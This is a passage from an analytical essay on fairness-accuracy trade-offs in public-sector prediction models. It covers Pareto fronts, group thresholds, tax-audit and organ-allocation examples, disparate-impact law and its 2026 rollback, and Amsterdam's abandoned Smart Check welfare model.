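Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, show that this cost has no general upper limit. When a model identifies high-risk people much better in one group than in another, and both groups have the same share of true cases, equal recall gives most of the places to the group the model predicts badly. Many of those places go to people who don't need help.

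They simulated two groups of equal size and compared three rules. One finds as many true cases as possible. Another, max-min fairness, here finds the same number of true cases per head in each group, which is the same as equal recall when the groups have equal rates of need. The third, proportional fairness, chooses the allocation that maximises

Σ (group's share of the population) × log(true cases found per head in the group).

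The table gives the results for a population of one million.

| Rule | Places for 1% of people | Places for 15% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Most true cases | 160 | 1,170 |
| Proportional fairness | 130 | 1,124 |
| Max-min fairness | 110 | 1,080 |

In the setting with places for 1% of people, the groups had equal rates of need, and requiring equal recall reduced the number of true cases found by nearly a third. Precision fell only from 1.6% to 1.1%, which officials would treat as negligible if they looked only for changes of more than one percentage point. For rare outcomes, an agency should also report the share of true cases lost.

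With places for 15%, the loss was about 8%. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that fairness causes little loss when budgets are tight, because the simulations also used different score distributions and so do not isolate the effect of the budget. In both studies, the loss depends on how far apart the scores are at the margin. The simulated gap in prediction quality was also extreme, far larger than any gap near the cut-offs in the four real programmes.

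An agency in this position can set a weaker requirement than equal recall. With calibrated scores and two groups of equal size, a proportionally fair rule always finds at least half as many true cases as the best possible rule. Bachmat and Livni Navon also propose a version of equal recall that ignores, for each group, the true cases the agency could not have found even by giving that group every place. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) reports that scarcity can also make the original disparity worse, and tests this on a US cancer registry and child-welfare data.

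The size of the trade-off also depends on the method. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani compared group thresholds with other methods on the same four problems. (They put the original disparities at 30% to 100%, a lower range than in the other paper.) One of the other methods constrained the model during training so that true cases in both groups were equally likely to be missed. This reduced disparities slightly in three settings and increased them in El Salvador. As with the fairness-constrained tax-audit models, the equality imposed in training did not hold at the top of the ranking.

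Another approach left the scores unchanged and searched the models already trained for a fairer one. For DonorsChoose, the search could remove the disparity only by giving up nearly half of the precision. In Johnson County, a disparity of 27% remained even after a large loss of precision, and in San Jose the search did not reduce the disparity at all. A front drawn from these models would have made the trade-off look severe, although changing the decision rule nearly eliminated it. An agency should therefore include group thresholds among its options before concluding that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy.

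### When the inputs force a conflict

In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu, Mu and Okumura work out when accuracy and fairness must conflict. They define accuracy as a low error rate in each of two groups and fairness as a small gap between the two rates, which makes three objectives.

The size of the trade-off depends on the inputs. Inputs are group-balanced if the most accurate rule for each group gives that group an error no higher than the other group's. They are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both rules. For example, frequent changes of address might indicate good credit among rich borrowers, who move for new jobs, and bad credit among poor borrowers, who move after evictions. A rule that is accurate for one group is then inaccurate for the other, so the inputs are balanced. Inputs tend to be skewed when they are more informative about one group, for instance because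 richer patients have better medical records.

With balanced inputs, moving along the front lowers one group's error and raises the other's, so fairness can never justify making predictions worse for both groups. With skewed inputs, the front has an extra section where narrowing the gap between the groups' errors requires raising both.

The trade-off between fairness and accuracy can be severe. In one example, half of a clinic's red patients and half of its blue patients are ill, and a yes-or-no test is wrong for 25% of red patients and 33% of blue patients. Following the test gives both groups their lowest error rates. If the clinic may not use group identity, it can narrow the gap between those rates only by ignoring the test for some patients at random. To close the gap completely, it has to ignore the test for everyone, which raises both error rates to 50%.

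If the clinic may use group identity, it can ignore the test for a third of red patients and keep its decisions for blue patients unchanged, which gives both groups an error of 33%. Equality now reduces accuracy much less, but blue patients still gain nothing. A second test that worked well for blue patients would help them directly and could also make skewed inputs balanced.

The published version of *Algorithm Design* (May 2026) considers regulators who control the inputs while someone else chooses the model. It concludes that if the inputs are not skewed, banning group identity is always a mistake by the regulator's own standards, whatever weight the regulator puts on fairness. This follows from the paper's definition of fairness as a gap in errors, which leaves out other reasons for a ban, such as an objection in principle to using race.

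The researchers applied the theory to two sets of medical records. For the hospital patients studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, the task was to predict which patients would be among the sickest 3%. The rule best for Black patients had an error of 4.2% for Black patients and 1.9% for White patients. The rule best for White patients had an error of 4.9% for Black patients and 1.8% for White patients. Both rules were more accurate for White patients, so the inputs were skewed and the conflict between fairness and accuracy was potentially strong. In 101,766 records of diabetes patients, by contrast, errors in predicting readmission were about 39% for both men and women under either group's best rule, so there was almost no trade-off.

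Part of the hospital gap reflects different rates of serious illness rather than the quality of the inputs. A rule that classed nobody as seriously ill would be wrong about 6% of Black patients and 2% of White patients, because those are the shares who were seriously ill. A comparison based on recall might give a different result.

### A flat front or an inefficient model

The claim that a model can be made fairer without losing accuracy can mean that the Pareto front is flat, so that even the best available model can become fairer with little loss of accuracy. It can also mean that the model in use is so far below the front that a better one would improve both objectives. Improving such a model does not show whether the front is flat.

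In the hospital records, Auerbach and colleagues found a model that selected sicker patients in both groups and narrowed the gap between the groups, so the hospital's software was inefficient. *Algorithm Design* found a strong conflict on the front in the same records. The two studies measured accuracy differently, but their results are compatible, because a hospital could replace its software without worsening accuracy or fairness and then face a hard choice about whether to narrow the gap further.

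The results of Rodolfa and colleagues are evidence of a nearly flat front. Group thresholds redistribute places using the same scores, so the improvement in fairness did not depend on better predictions. (A better set of scores might still have a steeper front.)

Evidence of inefficient models is common. Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021) found in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?* that, on standard test datasets, developers could often make a trained model somewhat fairer without losing accuracy by choosing better settings. This is a weaker result than removing a disparity entirely, which may explain why the search for a fairer model did so badly in the four public programmes.

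The largest recent study concerns US property tax. Counties estimate what each home is worth and tax it in proportion. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) compared these estimates with 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023. In 98% of counties, owners of cheaper homes were taxed on a larger share of their home's value. The main reason is that assessors know too little about each home, so their estimates are too close to the local average, which is too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones.

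Better information should improve both accuracy and fairness. For each county, the researchers trained one simple model on three property characteristics and another on every characteristic available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. In a second test, the researchers added neighbourhood data from the census to models that already used the counties' own estimates. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

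These shares cover only counties where both measures changed significantly. In the census test, about 85% of counties did not meet that condition, so cheap public data would clearly improve both measures in only a minority of places.

Joint improvement is not automatic either. For two models with the same average prediction, Smith and colleagues show that one measure of fairness changes in proportion to

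(Var_B − Var_A) − (MSE_B − MSE_A),

where Var is the variance of a model's predictions and MSE its mean squared error. If model B's error is lower by 0.02, it is also fairer unless the variance of its predictions is lower by more than 0.02. Extra information usually spreads predictions out, which is why both measures tend to improve. Appeals can have the opposite effect. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive homes appealed at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest. Correcting mainly their overestimates makes the assessments more accurate overall and less fair.

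Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already use good models. A county that can clearly improve both fairness and accuracy can do so before facing any trade-off, but the results don't show how hard the later choice between them would be.

### How far the 2021 result extends

The 2021 experiments used one kind of fairness measure in programmes that offer help, and neither of the 2026 studies, by Smith and colleagues and by Bachmat and Livni Navon, repeats them. Equal recall also makes selection less consistent. In the example with 500 places, people in group A with scores near 0.50 lose their places to people in group B with scores near 0.47. Someone who thinks that equal risk deserves equal treatment would call that unfair.

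Rodolfa and colleagues reply that the right measure depends on the programme's purpose, and that missed cases matter most when a programme offers help. Their choice is reasonable for mental-health outreach, but equalising another measure could affect accuracy differently. The bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues provides some evidence that the trade-off can be small for measures other than recall, because equalising release rates gave up little of the possible reduction in missed hearings. The 2021 experiments balanced one characteristic at a time, so they don't show whether an agency can equalise recall by both race and sex at once without losing much accuracy.

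The argument for equal recall is much weaker for tax audits. Lowering one group's threshold would mean auditing its members on weaker evidence, and more of the burden would fall on honest people in that group. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest looking at false positives when a decision is punitive. A tax agency would have to repeat the experiment with that measure.

Group thresholds may also be illegal. Fallah and colleagues note that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars US lenders from basing decisions on race or sex, and people commonly take this to rule out separate models for each group. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages separate models in hiring. These laws cover lending and employment, and three of the four 2021 settings defined groups by neighbourhood income, age for grade or school poverty. The objection is most serious in Johnson County, where the thresholds depended on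 race.

An agency that cannot use group thresholds has less reliable options. Removing the sensitive characteristic from the inputs made the models somewhat fairer for DonorsChoose and El Salvador, had no effect in San Jose, and made them slightly less fair in Johnson County. Changing the mix of groups and outcomes in the training data helped in some settings but never produced a fair model in Johnson County or San Jose.

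Better inputs are more promising where the current model is inefficient. Smith and colleagues added census data that did not include race, but the change lowered the average assessed value of homes in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black. They had no data on the race of individual homeowners, so they could not tell whether Black owners in those neighbourhoods would pay less.

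## Choosing one model from the front

Deleting the dominated models leaves a front, from which someone still has to choose one model. The tax-audit front for revenue and the no-change rate has five models, with revenue from $3.05 billion to $10.22 billion. An agency can fix weights in advance, ask people to compare options in pairs, give officials a short list of models, or follow a cap set by law. Each method gives power to different people and can be manipulated in a different way.

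### Weights fixed in advance

To combine the two tax objectives in a weighted sum, the agency has to set one price, the revenue it would give up to avoid a fruitless audit. The table shows the price at which each step along the front breaks even.

| Step | Extra revenue | Extra fruitless audits | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest classifier to boosted classifier | $1.00 billion | 7,875 | $127,000 |
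| Boosted classifier to LDA | $2.02 billion | 96,750 | $20,900 |
| LDA to boosted regression | $4.13 billion | 81,000 | $51,000 |
| Boosted regression to random forest regression | $0.02 billion | 37,125 | $540 |

The weighted sum picks the boosted regression at any price from about $540 to $34,600 and the boosted classifier from there to $127,000. (No price selects LDA.)

Legislators or senior officials could decide how much of one objective to give up for another, but engineers often set the weights themselves. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of self-driving cars, where engineers tune the weights on safety, comfort and progress in test scenarios. Nobody claims that the results are a defensible judgement about who should bear the risk.

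A developer who has already seen the results can choose a price that selects the model they prefer. Someone who wants the boosted regression could propose $10,000, $20,000 or $30,000, and each would look like a considered judgement. Publishing the price before training prevents this, but officials would then commit to a price without knowing how sharply the result changes around $34,600.

### Comparing options in pairs

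Few officials could put a price on a fruitless audit, but many could say which of two models they prefer. An official who prefers the boosted classifier to both the boosted regression and the random forest classifier implies a price above $34,600 and below $127,000. Those two preferences are enough to settle the choice, because a weighted sum selects the boosted classifier at any price in that range.

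People's answers are not perfectly consistent, so analysts often assume that the chance of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B))),

where U is the weighted sum for each option. They then look for the weights that make the recorded answers most likely, much as the PROGRESA researchers did with a ranking of households.

This can misread people who like compromises. Suppose an official prefers LDA to both boosted models. Preferring it to the classifier implies a price below $20,900, and preferring it to the regression implies a price above $51,000. The analysis would treat one answer as a mistake, although the official's preference is coherent and the Chebyshev rule also ranks LDA above both.

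In another version, the analytic hierarchy process, people compare the objectives directly. If respondents consider medical urgency twice as important as expected survival, and survival twice as important as distance, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The weakness is that respondents compare objectives without specified amounts, yet whether revenue matters more than fruitless audits depends on how much revenue and how many audits.

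The people who write the questions and recruit the respondents have a lot of influence over the result. Respondents can also exaggerate. If nine people want a weight of 0.2 and one wants 0.3, honest answers average 0.21, but that one person can raise the average to 0.28 by claiming to want 1.0. The median is 0.2 in both cases.

### Trade-off curves for organ transplants

When a donor liver becomes available in the US, the allocation rules determine how far it may travel. Offering it nationally gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but longer journeys cost more and can damage the organ.

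Wang describes a 2020 study by Bertsimas and colleagues that tested hundreds of possible rules in a simulation based on historical transplant records. The rules belonged to seven distribution schemes, one of which ranked all candidates in the country by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. If a patient 1,000 miles away has an urgency of 35 and a local patient has 31, a penalty of one point per 200 miles lowers the distant patient's score to 30, and the local patient gets the liver. The distant patient would get it, with a score of 33, if the penalty were one point per 500 miles.

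For each rule, the researchers recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and the severity of the recipients' illness. They plotted the results as trade-off curves, which showed which rules were dominated, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

*Multi-Objective Optimization for Public Policy* (Papalexopoulos, 2022) describes further work with the United Network for Organ Sharing on a national lung policy. The method combined data modelling, the views of interested parties and ethical theory. Trade-off curves and interactive tools let people without technical training see what different policies could achieve.

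The new lung policy, which took effect in March 2023, gave each candidate a score out of 100. Medical urgency and expected survival after the transplant each counted for up to 25 points, and being under 18 counted for 20. Traits that make a donor harder to find counted for 15 points, efficient delivery of the organ for 10, and having been a living donor for 5. While developing the policy, the transplant network had asked patients, clinicians and others to compare these considerations in pairs.

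The case shows that a public body can use trade-off curves to help set explicit weights for life-and-death decisions. It is weaker evidence that the curves led to better decisions. The thesis predates the policy, so it can't show how patients fared, and the weights came from a long consultation as well as from the analysis. The network has also changed the 2023 weights, revising the points for blood type within the first year.

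### A menu for officials in Los Angeles

A short menu shows officials a few finished options and their consequences. Ghani, in *Do we have to sacrifice accuracy in order to be fair?*, presents one from work on a Los Angeles jail-diversion project, which used predictions to decide who should get social services. It has three options:

- Efficiency, which is "72.7% efficient".
- Equality, at an additional cost of 2%.
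- Equity, also at an additional cost of 2%.

The slide doesn't define the options or give the base for the 2%. The 72.7% is probably precision. Equality probably means equal recall across racial groups, and equity probably means higher recall for groups that the justice system has treated worse. The 2% could be a loss of precision or the extra spending needed to reach the same number of true cases. In a programme with 150 places, losing two percentage points of precision would mean three fewer true cases, and 2% more spending would pay for about three more places.

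Either loss of precision is small. Rodolfa and colleagues similarly found that group thresholds changed average precision by at most one percentage point in four other settings. Either loss may also be smaller than the measurement error. With 150 places, a precision of 72.7% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, although the error in the difference between two options would usually be smaller.

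The menu shows the policy choice to people who would never read a Pareto front. Equality and equity have the same stated cost, so officials would have to decide which kind of fairness they want. Ghani doesn't report which option the city chose.

Developers influence officials' choice by deciding which models to offer them. A developer who wanted the IRS to pick the boosted classifier could offer it alongside the two random forests and leave out the boosted regression. The only option that raised more revenue would then have a no-change rate of 23.3%. Labels can also affect the choice, because few officials want to be seen rejecting an option labelled "equity". A fair presentation would define each option in plain terms, show the uncertainty and list the models on the front that the developers left out.

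### Whether the search method matters

Developers can build their priorities into the search or apply them afterwards, when choosing a model from the front. In *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, Champion (2025) calls the first approach a biased search and the second an unbiased search, without meaning that either is unfair. A biased search uses weights or limits to find the best model for particular priorities. An unbiased search improves several objectives at once and keeps the models that no other model dominates.

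Champion argues that biased and unbiased searches both reliably produce Pareto-optimal models, so developers have to justify their choice between them by values other than Pareto optimality. A biased search takes less computation if the agency needs only one model. An unbiased search usually maps the front more finely, gives officials more precise control and is easier to update with new data.

The main evidence is a 2022 comparison by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente, who predicted people's salaries while trying to reduce disparities by gender or race. The unbiased method dominated the biased one on parts of the front for gender, while the opposite happened for race. Across 40 datasets the biased method did slightly better, but the fronts were close.

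These results support the argument when the problem is convex. On non-convex problems, Liu and Vicente could not get good enough fronts from the biased method to make a comparison, and Champion accepts that the type of problem might matter. Weighted sums miss compromises like LDA, so an agency that wants one has a technical reason to use another method. Champion also assumes that new cases resemble the training data. With 40 true cases in the validation data, neither kind of search reliably identifies the real front.

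Champion is right that Pareto optimality leaves a choice open. But computing time, precision and ease of updating are reasons for choosing a search method, and they don't help an official decide between the two boosted models.

For officials without settled preferences, Champion suggests looking at "knees", where a small gain on one objective starts to require a large loss on another. The boosted regression is the sharpest knee on the tax front. Going further raises only $540 per extra fruitless audit, while going back to LDA gives up $51,000 for each one avoided. This is a good reason to reject the random forest regression but a weaker reason to choose the boosted regression, because the shape of the front does not show how much a fruitless audit harms a taxpayer. If the harm were worth $60,000, the boosted classifier would be the better choice.

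### Hard choices

An official may compare the two boosted models and prefer neither. If the models were equally good, a small improvement to one would make the official prefer it. If adding $20 million to the regression's revenue still leaves the official with no preference, the models were not equally good. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, and they call this check the small improvement test.

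Wang argues that multi-objective optimisation cannot identify these cases. A weighted sum gives every option a number, so either one option is better or the two are equal. A Pareto front can include both options, but it would also include two that are equally good, or two where almost everyone prefers the same one. Wang's example of the last kind is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each is better on one objective, so neither dominates.

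This also makes pairwise comparisons less reliable. Someone who chooses the boosted classifier may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference while thinking about the question. The recorded answer is the same in all three cases. Adding "incommensurable" as an option would help only if respondents could distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference, which Wang thinks is unrealistic in a large survey.

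Wang suggests a possible remedy: use several sets of weights, each representing a permissible view. The system prefers an option if every set ranks it first, and otherwise reports a hard choice. For the boosted models, the classifier is better at every price from $40,000 to $60,000. If the range is widened to $20,000 to $60,000, the regression is better at the lowest prices, so the system reports a hard choice. It still does so after the regression gains $20 million, because the break-even price rises only to about $34,700.

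The argument about weighted sums is sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on who makes the final choice. In the liver study, the computer only had to remove dominated rules, and people could recognise a hard choice for themselves. Wang accepts this, and is mainly concerned with systems that make the final decision. The problem would affect an agency that automatically deployed the model with the highest weighted sum.

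The remedy also leaves a value judgement to be made. Someone has to decide whether $20,000 is a permissible price, because that determines whether the choice between the boosted models counts as hard. If each view is a weighted sum, the system would also miss compromises like LDA.

It is also unclear how many policy choices are hard in Wang's sense. Some philosophers think that all hard choices come from not knowing which option is better. Officials may hesitate over the tax models because nobody has measured what an audit costs a taxpayer, and a good study might settle the matter. Wang's remedy would give the same result whether the weights differed because evidence was missing or because several answers were permissible. An agency should therefore find out what officials are unsure about before it treats a choice as incommensurable.

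Wang distinguishes two ways to make a choice that better evidence doesn't settle. One is to pick arbitrarily, and the other is to resolve the choice by forming a preference through deliberation. No known technology lets an AI system revise its own objectives as people do, and Wang is unsure whether anyone should build such technology. Public agencies already have ways to deliberate, such as hearings and votes.

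### A cap set by law

Lawmakers can make part of the choice by limiting one objective. A well-known example in US employment law is the four-fifths rule, a guideline from 1978. Under the rule, a practice has a disparate impact if a protected group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, 2025). If an employer interviews 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the limit of 0.8.

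The employer could meet the limit by interviewing 48% of the women. It could also interview only 56% of the men, which helps nobody. Employers can also influence the result by choosing how to define the groups and the applicant pool, or at which stage of hiring to measure selection.

The choice of outcome matters even more. In 2014 the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit and 1.04% of other claimants. If an agency applied a four-fifths test to the share of claimants who were not audited, the rates would be 97.00% and 98.96%, a ratio of 0.98. The agency would pass easily while auditing Black claimants at nearly three times the rate of other claimants.

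A cap also commits the agency to one idea of fairness. Champion summarises proofs that equal selection rates, equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing in every group generally conflict when groups have different rates of true cases. If 20% of one group and 10% of another are true cases, a model that selects exactly those people makes no errors but has a selection ratio of 0.5.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

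US law also has a more flexible approach, which compares a practice with its alternatives. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended this. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, courts have generally used three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
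3. The plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need.

The third step is to check whether another model dominates the employer's. Suppose the employer's model has a loss of 0.42 and a 12-point gap in selection rates. A model with a loss of 0.42 or less and a 5-point gap would be a less discriminatory alternative.

The answer depends on how a court measures performance. Cen and colleagues use overall loss, while Liu and colleagues require an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group. A model that keeps the overall loss the same but makes worse predictions for one group could pass only the first test.

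The law is also unclear about how much an organisation must spend. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US housing department stressed in 2020 that firms need not bear "materially greater costs". In 2023 the department said that some extra cost would not rule out an alternative.

Hays and colleagues offer a rule for when to stop looking. A developer retrains a model many times with different random choices and keeps the acceptable model with the smallest disparity. The search can stop when

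expected reduction in disparity from one more model ≤ c/b,

where *c* is the cost of training a model and *b* the value of reducing the disparity by one unit. If training costs $50 and a one-point reduction is worth $10,000, the developer can stop once the next model would reduce the gap by an average of 0.005 points or less. The developer doesn't know this average, so the method calculates an upper limit on it that holds with high probability.

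On public credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10. This makes a basic search practical for most agencies. But a certificate that further retraining is pointless applies only to the kind of model the developer retrained. They could search a narrow family of models and ignore different targets, inputs or decision rules, which sometimes make a much larger difference. Hays and colleagues say a developer who stops retraining can put the effort into other parts of the process.

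### Estimating the front from small models

Plaintiffs usually have less money and information than the organisation they are suing. They may be unable to train a comparable model, and developers often treat their models and data as trade secrets. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) calls for better tools to show when less discriminatory alternatives are likely to exist.

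Cen and colleagues propose estimating the front for a large model from small ones. They measure performance by log loss and unfairness by Δ, the difference between two groups' average scores. Their formula for the lowest loss at each gap has the form

loss(Δ) = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + s(Δ),

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model, *D* is the number of training cases and *s* is a curve with three more constants. More parameters or data lower the whole front by the same amount at every gap, without changing its shape.

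The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data and estimates of *N* and *D* for the large model in dispute. The plaintiff trains small models on the log loss plus a penalty for unfairness, varying the penalty's weight to trace a front. The plaintiff then fits the formula's seven constants to the results and puts in the disputed model's *N* and *D*.

Suppose C₂ is 10, C₃ is 0.5 and both models use the same number of training cases. Going from 10,000 parameters to a million reduces C₂/N^C₃ from 0.10 to 0.01, so the front falls by 0.09. If the small models reach a loss of 0.50 with a 5-point gap, a large one should reach 0.41 with the same gap. An employer whose large model has a loss of 0.42 and a 12-point gap would then have an alternative that is better on both measures.

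Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough. This is a bare minimum, because fitting the formula's seven constants to seven results leaves none to test whether the formula is right. The models must also differ in size, since models of one size can't be used to estimate its effect.

The tests used far more than seven models. Cen and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 characteristics each and tried 100 penalty weights three times each. They varied the number of parameters but not the amount of data. The predicted fronts were close to the measured ones, although several sets of constants fitted about equally well.

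They consider the method conservative, because the formula gives an upper limit on the lowest possible loss and a search can miss good models. This depends on assumptions about how the data arise. They also suggest that a plaintiff might fit a curve below every measured point, which could exaggerate how good the alternatives are. Without tests on real data, the method is more useful for justifying a request for access to a model than for proving that an alternative exists. It is also meant for large models, and someone challenging a random forest like those in the tax study could train another one instead.

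### Disparate-impact enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies largely abandoned disparate-impact enforcement during 2026. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional, as Knappenberger reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026). The office wants to limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and plaintiffs would need an equally effective alternative. A fairer but slightly less accurate model from the front would therefore not qualify as an alternative.

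The Transportation Department rescinded part of its civil rights rules the same month, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July and will treat harmful disparities as discrimination only if they are intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Both departments' rules cover public bodies that receive federal money, such as transit agencies and school districts.

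In August the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively make companies consider race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). By October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

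The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had earlier urged lenders to search for less discriminatory models, removed disparate-impact liability from its lending rules. Two groups sued on 29 October to restore it, according to their lawyers' press release (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second lawsuit against the change.

Workers can still bring their own disparate-impact cases, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. The Supreme Court has agreed to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the decision could also affect employment law.

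## Amsterdam's welfare model and the aims no front contained

Between 2019 and 2023 Amsterdam built a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate, then abandoned it after a pilot of a few months. A better Pareto front could have revealed some of the model's problems early, but it could not have settled the objection that the city should not use a model for this purpose at all.

### What the city wanted from Smart Check

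When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to the city's investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, which may delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

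The city designed Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. Lighthouse Reports, which investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, found three aims in the city's internal documents. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while rejecting a larger share of those it investigated, to avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and to do better than its caseworkers. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

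Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up contributions from its inputs, so staff can see how much each one raised or lowered the score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that could stand in for them. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. An employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated and a third made the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry.

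The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, and the target was whether city staff had considered the case worth investigating. The city admitted that these labels were partly subjective.

### One model, four measures of fairness

Lighthouse obtained results for the first version of the model, broken down by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
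| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and for Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations.

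To test the first version, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be flagged wrongly as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

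The developers responded by reweighting the training data. They gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals among cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases. This nearly removed the gap on the city's chosen measure, and internal tests found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

However, the gap on the last measure in the table grew. This would make sense if the new model flagged fewer non-Dutch applicants, because it would probably have dropped the weakest cases first, leaving even fewer mistakes among those it still flagged. The model also became less fair to full-time parents. Lighthouse describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong. The proofs that Champion summarises rule out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together.

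### The pilot in 2023

Between April and August 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse reports that investigations increased, while the share that proved justified was about the same as under caseworkers. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be flagged wrongly, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

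The city's account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes a final evaluation in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives and an inconclusive test for bias. Neither account settles how the model compared with caseworkers. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no human decisions from the same months to compare it with. (The MIT Technology Review article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.)

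The evidence of bias against women is also weak. If the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men, women would have been wrongly flagged 22% more often than men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

The increase in investigations more likely came from the makeup of the training data. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications merited investigation, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9%. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but would not necessarily have fixed the new bias.

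In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about another year to test and refine it. The city council agreed to end the pilot the following April, and caseworkers took over the screening again.

### What a better front could have shown

The city could have found the problem with parents before the pilot, because Lighthouse found it in results from the earlier tests. A spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children. With separate objectives for sex and parenthood, the developers would have seen that reweighting by nationality narrowed one gap and widened another. The reversal in the pilot was harder to foresee, although intervals and a test on later applications would have shown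 how uncertain the result was.

The comparison should also have included the caseworkers as an option. If Lighthouse is right about the pilot, the caseworkers dominated Smart Check on two of the city's objectives, because they investigated fewer people and were right about equally often. But more investigations at the same success rate also find more incorrect applications. If the city had made finding them a third objective, both options would have been on the front, and officials would have had to decide how many extra investigations were worth doing to find one more incorrect application.

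The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, raised different objections. The city presented the model to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council called for the project to end. It argued that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the city used algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control. It also objected to the use of age as an input. The developers removed age and several other variables but went ahead with the pilot.

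Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, agreed with the council that the project should stop. He thought fixing one bias would leave others among smaller groups, such as migrant women in particular postcodes. He also thought the city had not shown enough need for the model to justify the risk, and asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

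Supporters of the project could point to the bias in the existing process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said that stopping it was also a decision to return to biased caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so. In her view, the city should have dealt with the rising cost of living, the paperwork and its distrust of people on welfare.

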